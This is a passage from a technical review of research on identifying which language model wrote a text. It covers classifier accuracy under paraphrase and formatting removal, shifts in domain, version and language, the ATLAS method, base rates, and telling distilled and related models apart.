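A logistic regression then had to name the model from one group of features, or from all four combined. To see which clues were fragile, Modarres and colleagues repeated the test on altered responses. The alterations T1 to T3 are cumulative. T1 cuts off the beginning and end of a response (15 words on each side if it has more than 50), T2 also removes the formatting, and T3 also removes capital letters, punctuation and emojis. For P2, GPT-4o mini paraphrased the whole original response. P2* is that paraphrase after all the removals of T3. The accuracies, in percent, were:

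| Version | Behavioral | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| T1: ends cut off | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| T2: formatting removed too | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| T3: punctuation removed too | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| P2: paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| P2*: paraphrased, then as T3 | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

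Every figure is above chance (12.5%), including the 55.9% for texts without their original wording, formatting, beginning or end.

Lexical features account for most of the accuracy. Adding the other three groups raises accuracy by only 1.3 points on the original responses, and on T1 to T3 the combination is no better than lexical features alone. The other groups help more once a paraphrase has replaced much of the vocabulary. Behavioral features are the most fragile. They lose half their accuracy by T3, because many of them count things that T2 and T3 delete. These deletions also lower the accuracy of lexical features somewhat, since character sequences can include asterisks and commas.

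Removing the beginning and end of each response lowers accuracy with the combined features by five points, which fits the finding that models have stock openings. Endings also help identify the model. In a further test on P2*, limited to responses of at least 400 words, accuracy was about 27% using only the last 50 words, compared with about 22% using only the first 50 or the middle 50.

#### Why the accuracy is below 97%

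The best figure for original responses, 81.4%, is far below the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues reached for their chat systems. Ko and colleagues reached 99.6% accuracy with newer models, so these haven't become that much harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues' experiment differed from Sun and colleagues' in other ways. It had eight candidates instead of five. Its classifier learned from about 640 responses per model instead of 10,000, because there were 799 prompts and a fifth of them were set aside for testing each time. It also used fixed features, whereas Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a large encoder.

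The two logistic regressions on TF-IDF features are the most comparable. One scored 80.1% with eight candidates and the other 85.5% with five, and the additional candidates and smaller training set could easily explain the gap. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the combined accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.0%. Most of the shortfall in accuracy therefore seems to come from the fixed features and the small number of examples rather than the final step of the classifier.

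#### Subtracting what the prompt determines

Modarres and colleagues also tried a variant of the semantic features. For each prompt, they averaged the vectors of all eight responses and subtracted this average from each one:

$$e'_m = e_m - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} e_j$$

Here $e_m$ is the vector of model $m$'s response. The vectors of eight answers about polar bears all reflect that subject, and the subtraction removes this shared part. Accuracy on the original responses rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, higher than for any of the standard groups. An encoder's vector thus contains information about the writer that a classifier can't easily use until the shared subject is removed.

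The method doesn't work for a single text of unknown origin, because it needs the other candidates' answers to the same prompt. A preference pair, however, always contains two answers to one prompt.

### Does a signature that survives paraphrase lie in the meaning?

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every response, and a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the right chat system 91.4% of the time. That is about six points below the accuracy on the original texts, which they report as 97.8% in this comparison and 97.1% elsewhere. They conclude that meaning plays a larger role in identifying the source than the exact choice of words.

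The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a paraphrase preserves much more than meaning. The paraphrase of ChatGPT's answer on loneliness has the same eleven numbered suggestions in the same order. Each suggestion still has a bold title, and the answer still ends with a reminder that everyone experiences loneliness differently. Some of the wording is also the same, including the phrase "reading, painting, cooking, or playing a musical instrument". Formatting alone was enough to identify 73.1% of the chat systems' responses, so the surviving layout could account for a good part of the 91.4%.

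Translating a response into Chinese removes the English words but keeps the layout, the order of the points and the relative length of the response. It can also preserve habits of wording. If a model begins with "Certainly", the translation will probably begin with a Chinese equivalent.

Summaries are better evidence because condensing each response into one paragraph removes lists and bold titles and makes lengths more similar. With summaries written by GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the chat systems fell to 58.1%, still almost three times the chance level. The summary of the loneliness answer mentions all eleven suggestions in their original order, so a classifier could still use how many points a model includes, which ones it picks and how it arranges them. These are choices of content, and "meaning" is a rather broad word for them.

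The P2* texts of Modarres and colleagues lack the original formatting, punctuation and wording, but they have a similar limitation. GPT-4o mini paraphrased them under instructions to keep the broad organization of paragraphs and lists and to stay within 85% to 115% of the original length, so the selection and order of the content, and its length, largely survived. On these texts, lexical features were still more accurate than semantic ones, at 53.9% against 41.9%. One would expect the opposite if the signature lay mainly in the meaning.

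The "semantic" features capture more than meaning. Between T1 and T3, the responses lost their formatting, capital letters and punctuation but kept all their words in the same order. Their meaning hardly changed, yet the accuracy of the semantic features fell from 60.8% to 50.9%. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's vectors also contain information about vocabulary, style and structure, and that "semantic" describes only their main purpose.

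#### Measuring choices of content directly

Russell and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring content separately from style. They collected 10,272 short stories by human authors and had a language model work out a writing prompt from each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 304 fixed questions about every story. Most were about the narrative, such as how often the story jumps in time or whether the main character's choices bring about the ending, and 39 were about style.

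A classifier then had to identify which of the six sources (five models and the human authors) wrote each story. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the six sources, in percent. Guessing would score about 16.7.

| Information available to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Style questions only | 60.4 |
| Narrative questions only | 68.4 |
| All 304 questions | 77.3 |
| Full text, simple TF-IDF classifier | 99.5 |

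Models make recognizable choices of content. In this study, for example, GPT-5.4 used gossip to advance its plots more often than the other sources did. But word frequencies in the full text identified the source almost perfectly, while answers about the narrative were much less accurate. The average score also overstates how distinct the models are, because the human stories were the easiest to recognize. From narrative answers alone, the score was 88.5 for the human authors and 77.1 for Claude, but between 55 and 60 for DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi.

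Gemini 3 Flash read the full stories, so their style could have influenced its answers about the plot. To check this, Russell and colleagues had a model rewrite clichés, overblown prose and similar passages in 278 stories by Gemini. Their narrative classifier for telling human from AI stories scored 95.5 on the originals and 93.9 on the edited versions, so style seems to have had little influence, at least on that easier task. Stories of around 5,000 words also leave a model far more freedom over content than a question about cheese does.

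Modarres and colleagues found that this freedom affects how accurately a classifier can identify the model. They trained a classifier on three of their four sets of prompts and tested it on the fourth, which contained five types of task. It identified the right model for 84.7% of explanations, 95.3% of arguments and advice, and 87.8% of creative texts. When the prompt supplied the content, accuracy was only 35.9% for rewriting a passage and 39.4% for combining four notes. But these prompts also supplied much of the wording, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the signature is due to content. A cleaner test would give every model the same points to cover, in the same order and at the same length, but leave the wording to the model.

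### What happens to a classifier that never saw rewritten text

The 91.4% for paraphrased responses has another limitation. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase both the training and test texts. Because the same model had reworded every text, its style didn't help distinguish them, and the classifier could learn the differences that remained. An investigator who receives a reworded text often has a classifier trained only on original responses.

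Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained a classifier based on BERT to distinguish human writers and six language models of the time. Its average F1 score fell from 0.77 on original texts to 0.33 after ChatGPT had paraphrased them once, and only slightly further after a second and a third paraphrase. On paraphrased texts, the classifier was recognizing the paraphraser's style instead of the original author's. It mostly attributed these texts to ChatGPT, and when Tripto and colleagues counted the paraphraser as the correct author, the score was only about 7% lower than on the originals.

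*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested classifiers with and without rewritten examples on the same task. Seven models wrote texts about financial risks, and other models then rewrote them in four ways: translating them into another language and back, paraphrasing them, imitating the style of companies' annual reports, and trying to make the source harder to identify. A logistic regression on character sequences then predicted which model wrote the original text. The table gives its accuracy in percent, and chance is about 14%.

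| Rewriting of the test texts | Trained on originals only | Trained with this type of rewriting | Trained with the other three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 51.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Style of annual reports | 49.0 | 99.3 | 83.4 |
| Attempt to hide the source | 44.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The paraphrases thus contained almost everything needed to identify the original model, but a classifier trained only on originals misidentified it about half the time. The accuracy of a similar classifier based on words fell from 98.7% on original texts to 53.1% on paraphrases. Training data for attribution should therefore include rewritten responses whenever someone may have reworded the text. These needn't match the suspected rewriting exactly, as the last column shows, although all four types are fairly similar and the texts cover a single subject. Paraphrasing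 preference data may not hide its source from a reward model, which can learn whatever clues remain when it is trained on the paraphrases.

Rewriting can mislead a classifier without making it less confident. Armstrong also tested a version that could decline to answer when several sources seemed plausible. It nearly always declined on paraphrased texts, naming a single wrong source in only 0.3% of cases, but it named one in 41% of cases on texts in the style of annual reports.

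## Testing a classifier on new subjects, model versions and languages

When held-out texts come from the same prompt source and model versions as the training texts, a high score doesn't show whether the classifier learned traits that appear in all of a model's writing or only differences specific to that setting.

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined 5,028 answers from five systems, including Grok and the search service Perplexity, to questions about brands and products. A logistic regression on character sequences identified the right system for 97.84% of the answers to prompts it had not seen. Żatuchin then held out one batch that a different script had collected, with web search switched on and prompts that mostly asked for sources. The classifier correctly identified all 120 Perplexity answers in this batch but none of the 120 Grok answers. The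 cause could be the new collection method or a different version of Grok. The two can't be separated because nobody had recorded which version wrote some of the earlier answers.

More careful tests change one condition at a time. The usual order, from mild to severe, is a new source of prompts, a new domain (such as patents instead of news), a new version of a known model, and a new domain and version together. A change of language is a separate test.

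### A new source of prompts

Sun and colleagues collected answers from their four instruction-trained models to UltraChat and three other sets of prompts. Cosmopedia is for generating synthetic training data, while LmsysChat and WildChat contain real conversations with chatbots. They trained one classifier on each set and tested it on all four. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows, where chance is 25%:

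| Tested on | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on WildChat | Trained on LmsysChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| UltraChat | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| WildChat | 94.9 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| LmsysChat | 88.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 91.8 |

Classifiers tested on a set they weren't trained on were 88.3% to 99.1% accurate, never more than 3.7 percentage points below the classifier trained on that set. The choice of test set affected accuracy more than the choice of training set, because some prompts reveal less of a model's style than others. Every classifier, even the one trained on LmsysChat, did best on Cosmopedia and worst on LmsysChat.

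Modarres and colleagues found a larger loss with eight candidates and much less training data. They held out each of their four prompt sets in turn, and accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with 81.4% when the training data included prompts from every set. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on two of the sets, and 68.6% and 67.9% on the other two. The first two sets are samples from the same source, so holding one out left very similar prompts in the training data. The lower figures therefore better indicate how the classifier would do on a new source.

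The 68.6% is for the set that includes rewriting a passage and combining notes, and on those two tasks accuracy fell below 40%. The drop varied widely by model. When the task was to combine four notes, the classifier recognized all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 90% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only 12.5% to 40% of each of the other six models' answers. Claude and Llama may keep more of their own style on such tasks. Or the classifier may have named them too readily when the text gave it little evidence, since a classifier that always answered "Claude" would also recognize every Claude text.

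### A new domain and a new version

Ko and colleagues built their benchmark, MAABench, to measure the effects of changes in domain and version, separately and together. It covers four versions of each of five model families, counting all GPT models as one family and all Claude models as another. They train every classifier only on the oldest version of each family.

| Family | Version in the training data | Later versions, used only for testing |
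|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 3 (January 2025) | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, a 2026 release of Small |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout |

All texts are plain prose of 90 to 220 words. The training texts come from four domains: news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The two new domains are patent abstracts and questions for online forums. For the new domains, Ko and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a request. They replaced a list of requirements with an instruction to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online community. The domain test therefore can't separate the effect of the new subjects from the effect of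 the new instructions.

Ko and colleagues compared ten methods. The table shows the accuracy of three of them in percent, where chance is 20%. Sniffer, from 2023, measures how well four unmodified language models predict a text. ATLAS is Ko and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Same conditions | New domain | New version | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffer | 76.00 | 64.51 | 51.97 | 47.57 |
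| Sun and colleagues' method | 99.56 | 95.04 | 71.98 | 65.27 |
| ATLAS | 99.72 | 97.97 | 84.30 | 74.27 |

Sun and colleagues' method misattributes about one text in 230 under the training conditions, one in 20 on new domains, and more than one in four on new model versions. Three other methods, which fine-tune the same encoder in different ways, came within two points of it on every test, so the problem isn't specific to one way of training a classifier. These four methods and ATLAS all scored between 99.50% and 99.72% under the training conditions but differed by up to 14 points on new versions, so held-out accuracy doesn't show how well a method will handle them.

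When Ko and colleagues increased the number of training texts per family from 1,000 to about 30,000, the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method on new versions rose only from 60.0% to 71.0%. Each family's texts still came from a single version. An investigator who can sample several releases should probably train on all of them, so that the classifier can learn what they have in common, but MAABench does not test this.

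### How ATLAS works

An ordinary classifier learns whatever best separates the training texts. That may be a handful of habits, and the next release may drop them. ATLAS doesn't learn to separate the families. It learns to predict the text of each family, and then compares how probable a new text is under each set of predictions. It works as follows:

1. The starting point is a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights stay fixed.
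2. Each family gets a small add-on. This consists of a learned vector placed before the text and a LoRA correction $B_kA$ to the model's weights, where all families share $A$ and each family $k$ has its own $B_k$. Training adjusts the add-on so that the model predicts each next token in that family's texts as well as possible. All the add-ons together contain about 25 million weights, or 0.33% of the model.
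3. To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once with each add-on. This gives a probability $p_{k,t}$ for every token $t$ under every family $k$.
4. At each token, ATLAS compares each family with all the others and *clips* the result, which means that no ratio can exceed 1:

$$r_{k,t} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left(\frac{p_{k,t}}{p_{j,t}},\, 1\right)^{1/T}$$

5. ATLAS averages these scores over all tokens, and over four values of the constant $T$ (1, 2, 4 and 8). It names the family with the highest average.

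A family scores 1 on a token if no other family gives that token a higher probability. Its score falls toward 0 as the others predict the token better.

#### Three tokens and two families

Suppose that the candidates are GPT and Claude and that the text has only three tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and $T$ is 1:

| Token | Probability under GPT | Probability under Claude | Score for GPT | Score for Claude |
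|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The simplest way to compare the families would be to multiply the probabilities. GPT would get 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.0012 and Claude 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.003 = 0.0003, so GPT would score four times as high. That result depends entirely on the third token, which is 100 times as probable under GPT. It might be an unusual name that was common in GPT's training texts. Clipping limits GPT's score for that token to at most 1, so Claude scores higher overall because it predicts the other two tokens better.

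Larger values of $T$ bring all the scores closer to 1 and make the comparison behave more like simple multiplication. The averages for GPT and Claude are 0.63 and 0.70 when $T$ is 2, 0.78 and 0.77 when it is 4, and 0.88 and 0.85 when it is 8. GPT's average is slightly higher in the last two cases, but Claude's is higher over all four values of $T$, at 0.75 compared with 0.69.

#### What the improvement means

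ATLAS lowers the error rate on new model versions from 28.0% to 15.7%. The newer models' texts therefore contain a good deal of information about their model family that ordinary classifiers don't use.

Most of ATLAS's improvement over Sun and colleagues' method comes from comparing likelihoods. With 10,000 training texts per family, their method was right on 66.0% of texts from new versions. A basic form of ATLAS, without clipping and with only the learned vector differing between families, reached 76.1%. Giving each family its own $B_k$ raised this to 78.2%, and adding clipping then raised it to 82.8%.

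The advantage also appears on data that Ko and colleagues didn't create. OpenTuringBench contains news articles by seven small open models, but one of its tests uses essays instead. ATLAS identified the right model for 95.7% of the essays, compared with 62.2% for the best of the other methods. But on texts in which the models had revised or continued human writing, even ATLAS was right only 41.9% of the time.

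Attribution across versions is still unreliable. When the domain and the version both change, ATLAS gets about one text in four wrong, and its accuracy falls as the versions get further from the one in its training data. Most of the errors attribute other models' texts to Claude. With both changes, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Even if it had labelled every Claude text correctly, at most 57% of the texts it attributed to Claude would have been Claude's. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest of the five models in the training data, so newer models may resemble it more than their own predecessors.

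Ko and colleagues have also used ATLAS to look for the teachers of distilled models. For this purpose, resemblance between model families is evidence rather than a source of error.

### Another language

Classifiers can also identify models from responses in other languages. Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate their prompts into Persian and Chinese and collected new responses from the same eight models. A classifier trained and tested in the same language identified the correct model for 86.4% of the Persian responses and 83.6% of the Chinese ones, compared with 81.4% for English.

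These habits carry over poorly from one language to another. Word and character frequencies are the best clues within a language but are of little use across different scripts, so Modarres and colleagues left them out of this test. The table shows the percent accuracy using their semantic features, which are vectors from a general-purpose encoder. Chance accuracy is 12.5%.

| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Persian | Tested on Chinese |
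|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.0 | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Persian | 16.8 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 39.4 | 68.5 |

Adding the features for layout, vocabulary and grammar raised the average across the six language changes only from 30.6% to 33.4%. The gain was small partly because the grammar features come from a program made for English.

Subtracting each prompt's average vector worked much better, averaging 53.0%. But this requires every candidate's answers to a few hundred prompts in the new language, and anyone who can collect those can instead train a far more accurate classifier in that language.

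### Several texts from one source

An investigator who has many texts that probably share a source, such as all the posts of one account, can combine the weak evidence from each. If a classifier choosing between two models is right on 60% of texts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 texts is right about 85% of the time, and one over 101 texts about 98%.

In practice, errors are often not independent, and using more texts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. ATLAS attributed more than half of the Gemini texts from new versions and domains to Claude. A vote over many such texts would almost certainly give Claude as the answer, and the investigator would be more confident in that wrong answer than after reading one text.

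Accuracy on a new subject also depends on which features the classifier uses. Żatuchin summarized sets of responses by features such as how many brands they mentioned. On gift questions, Gemini 3 Flash named 8.4 brands per answer and GPT-5.2 named 0.9, but on questions about the leading brands in an industry, GPT-5.2 named slightly more. A classifier trained on ten summaries of the industry answers got all 22 summaries of the gift answers wrong. Classifying single responses by their character sequences was still about 90% accurate across the two subjects, compared with 50% for guessing.

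*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) instead uses distribution testing, which treats a set of texts as a sample from an unknown distribution and tests whether that distribution matches one suspect model's. The set may be mixed, so the test distinguishes between two cases, for example that at least 90% of the texts come from the suspect model or that at most 10% do.

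Their program, Anubis, draws as many fresh texts from the suspect model as there are unknown texts. It then calculates how probable each text in both sets is under that model and sorts the texts into bands, each covering a factor of two in probability. If 30% of the suspect's own texts fall into a band, about 30% of the unknown texts should too. Anubis also compares how often each text occurs in the two sets, because different models could fill the bands in the same proportions with different texts. It rejects the suspect if either difference is too large.

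Canonne and colleagues tested this on short Python programs written by three small code models, with up to 2,000 programs for each problem. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a set of programs mostly from the suspected model scores higher than a set mostly from another model. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was above 0.9 when the suspected model wrote at least 90% of the first set and at most 30% of the second.

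This test can reject every suspect, unlike a vote among listed candidates. It also avoids the problem of an outdated classifier, because it compares the texts with samples from the exact version suspected. But few investigators have a thousand answers to a single prompt, and the method requires the suspect model's probabilities, which some providers don't release.

### Generators outside the list

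A closed-set classifier can be confident about a text by an unlisted model because its probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed ones. The usual remedy is a threshold. If the highest probability is below it, the classifier gives no answer. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested how well this works. They had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words and left one model at a time out of the training data. A good method should then decline to name an author for the missing model's books. The table shows F1 scores for methods with the larger of two training sets:

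| Method | Listed models, familiar genres | Listed models, new genres | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| TopFormer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The first four methods learn from labelled examples. TRACE, developed by Shetty and colleagues, records how GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token changes through a book and finds the known book with the most similar pattern. The scores in the last column vary a lot with how they divided the books, so the ranking is uncertain, but every method does much worse on an unlisted model than on a new genre. The texts are whole books, so short length can't be the reason.

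A confidence threshold relies on the classifier being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, which holds less reliably on text unlike its training data. In Żatuchin's experiment, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points on familiar kinds of text and nearly 10 on a new subject. Asking a language model to name the writer without a list of candidates, as Desai and colleagues did, avoids the fixed list, but even the most accurate model they tested got the lab right for only 60% of the texts.

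### How common the suspected model is

Even a classifier that works as advertised can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose that it checks for one particular model. It flags 97% of the texts which that model wrote (its sensitivity) and 1% of all others (its false positive rate). How far to trust a flag depends on the share of texts that come from the model, called the *base rate*:

| Per 10,000 texts | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
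|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 485 | 97 |
| Written by others | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 49% |

In general, with sensitivity $s$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In a test with five equally common candidate models, the base rate is 20% and a flag from the same classifier would be right 96% of the time. Benchmarks are usually balanced like this, so positive results look more trustworthy there than they are in settings where the model is rare.

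For 95% of flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of texts by other writers. Those writers need to include new models with a similar style, because a false positive rate measured on human texts or old models is weak evidence of the rate on such models.

Testing a second text from the same source makes the result much more reliable if the classifier's errors on the two texts are independent. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that the model wrote the texts are 1 to 99 before the test. Each flag multiplies those odds by 97 (a true positive rate of 97% divided by a false positive rate of 1%), so after two flags they are about 95 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

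### Checking an accuracy claim

These questions cover the main ways in which an accuracy figure can mislead:

- How many candidates were there, and what would guessing score?
- Does the figure refer to the lab, the family or the exact model?
- Did the test prompts come from a new source, or only from unused parts of the training source?
- Which model versions wrote the training texts, and which wrote the test texts?
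- Did all candidates have the same instructions, tools and length limits?
- Do the language, task and length match the texts in question?
- Which model does the classifier name when it is wrong?
- What does it do with texts by humans and unlisted models?
- What is its false positive rate, and how common is the suspected model among the texts it will check?

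## Telling apart related and distilled models

Most of the high accuracies reported so far are for telling apart models from different developers. Models from the same developer usually share much of their training data and methods, and a distilled model is trained on another model's answers. Both relationships make models write more alike, so classifiers confuse them more often.

### Sizes and releases within a family

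Sun and colleagues trained their usual classifier on responses from four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. It named the right size for 59.8% of responses, where guessing gives 25%. With four instruction-trained models from different developers, the same method had reached 96.3%. Separate classifiers for each pair of sizes had these accuracies, in percent:

| | 14B | 32B | 72B |
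|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 77.0 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| 14B | | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| 32B | | | 84.8 |

A classifier separated the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the instruction-trained version much more easily, with 96.8% accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the base version again received web text to continue instead of questions. If it did, the difference in prompts may explain part of that accuracy.

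Modarres and colleagues tested newer models in pairs, using logistic regression on all four of their feature groups together. The table shows some of the results in percent, where guessing gives 50%:

| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | size | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B | size | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | release | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, its 0731 update | release | 66.7 |
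| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | generation | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B | size | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | size | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | size and generation | 82.9 |
| Mistral Small 3, Mistral Small 3.2 | release | 94.4 |

The six Llama pairs ranged from 61.4% to 72.1%. The difference in size between two models is a poor predictor of how hard they are to tell apart. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differ almost ninefold in size but are the hardest pair in the table, while two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of weights are easy to separate. A developer can evidently change a model's style a great deal between releases, which helps explain why classifiers trained on an old release do badly on newer ones.

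An accuracy of 61% is of little use for a single text, so telling such models apart requires a vote across the predictions for many texts from the same source.

A fine-tuned encoder with more training data would probably separate many of the pairs better. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average vector, accuracy for the two Claude models rose to 92.9%. With only two candidates, subtracting the average leaves half the difference between the two responses' vectors. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore give a classifier more information than either answer alone.

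Editing a response can easily obscure the differences between models in the same family. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the responses and Modarres and colleagues removed their ends, formatting and punctuation, accuracy on the Llama pairs was only 54.7% to 59.9%.

### Teachers and their students

Modarres and colleagues also compared three students with their teachers. The last column gives the accuracy after the same paraphrasing and stripping.

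| Teacher | Student | Original responses (%) | Altered responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.56 | 65.57 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.62 | 83.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.94 | 62.84 |

All three students were easier to tell from their teachers than any two of the Llama models were from each other. The Mistral pair is probably a special case, because the student may have written answers of an unusual length or with a lot of repetition. Counts of layout features alone separated the pair with 99.3% accuracy, and still reached 98.4% without formatting and punctuation, when there is little left to count except length and repetition. Paraphrasing the original responses lowered the accuracy to 73.1%.

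Distillation can make a student more like its teacher even if the two remain easy to tell apart. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compared a Qwen student with its Qwen teacher before and after distillation. A small Llama model received one answer from each and had to pick the teacher's. Counting only the pairs for which it made the same choice in both orders, it was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after. A trained classifier might have found more differences, so the drop is more informative than either figure.

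### Fine-tuned variants of one model

To study smaller differences, Modarres and colleagues made a series of models that differ by controlled amounts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B separately on two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, with 1,200 examples each time. They used LoRA but added only a fraction $\alpha$ of the learned correction $\Delta W$ to the original weights $W_0$:

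$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

The original model has $\alpha = 0$ and the fully fine-tuned one has $\alpha = 1$. Six more versions lie between them, with values from 0.05 to 0.8. Every version answered the same 799 prompts, and a logistic regression had to separate two versions at a time. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over both maths collections and all strengths, where guessing gives 50%:

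| Features | Llama, against the original | Llama, against the next weaker version | Qwen, against the original | Qwen, against the next weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 59.3 | 52.5 | 68.4 | 56.6 |
| Stylometric | 58.4 | 51.5 | 68.9 | 56.0 |
| Lexical | 60.2 | 51.5 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Semantic | 58.5 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 55.4 |

The models became easier to tell from the original as $\alpha$ increased. Neighbouring versions were almost indistinguishable for Llama and only slightly easier to separate for Qwen, which is unsurprising because they differ by at most a fifth of the correction.

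The test prompts were general requests, so fine-tuning on 1,200 maths solutions was enough to change how the models write about other things. Only the weights differed between the models, which avoids a weakness of tests on commercial models, whose answers may also reflect hidden instructions or the provider's software. However, the experiment covered only two base models and two maths collections, and other kinds of fine-tuning may leave stronger or weaker traces.

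In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase trained three models from scratch on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. A fine-tuned encoder identified the right model for 46.1% of texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 55.6% for three models of different sizes trained on the same text, and 85.0% for six public models trained on different data, where guessing would give 16.7%. The public models also differ in design, but the higher accuracy suggests that much of what makes a model recognizable comes from its training data.

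### How habits pass through training data

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers makes each next token in those answers as probable as possible. The loss treats a stock phrase in the same way as a useful fact. Suppose that a teacher opens 30% of its answers with "Certainly", and that the student gives this opening a probability of $q$. The average loss on the choice of opening is then

$$-0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln (1 - q)$$

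The loss is 1.39 when $q$ is 0.01 and 1.64 when $q$ is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.3, the teacher's rate. Training therefore pushes the student toward that rate, whether or not anyone wanted it to pick up the phrase.

In the first of two experiments on this effect, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

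In the second, they fine-tuned two copies of base Qwen2.5 7B on answers to UltraChat prompts, one with answers from instruction-trained Llama and the other with answers from instruction-trained Gemma. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9% accuracy, close to the 99.9% for Llama and Gemma themselves.

Together, the experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model's recognizable style depends more on the source of the answers it was fine-tuned on than on the pretrained model. But the second experiment doesn't directly show that each student resembles its own teacher, because the classifier was trained on the students' texts. A direct test would require training a classifier on the teachers' texts and then using it to classify the students' texts.

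### Tracing a student to its teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five possible teachers a GPT-2 student had been distilled from. Comparing the overall similarity of the student's texts to each teacher's did hardly better than guessing. A logistic regression on common sequences of four parts of speech was right roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The teachers' grammatical habits had thus survived distillation, but too weakly for reliable identification. Identification was also hard because four of the five teachers came from two developers.

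Ko and colleagues had more success with ATLAS, which compares how well a language model predicts a text after adapting to each candidate family. They trained it on GPT, Claude and Gemini only, then applied it to six public models whose creators state which teacher they used. Each student wrote about 2,000 texts. For every text, ATLAS calculated the average log-probability per token under each family's add-on, $s_k$, and under the unmodified language model, $s_0$. The score for family $k$ was

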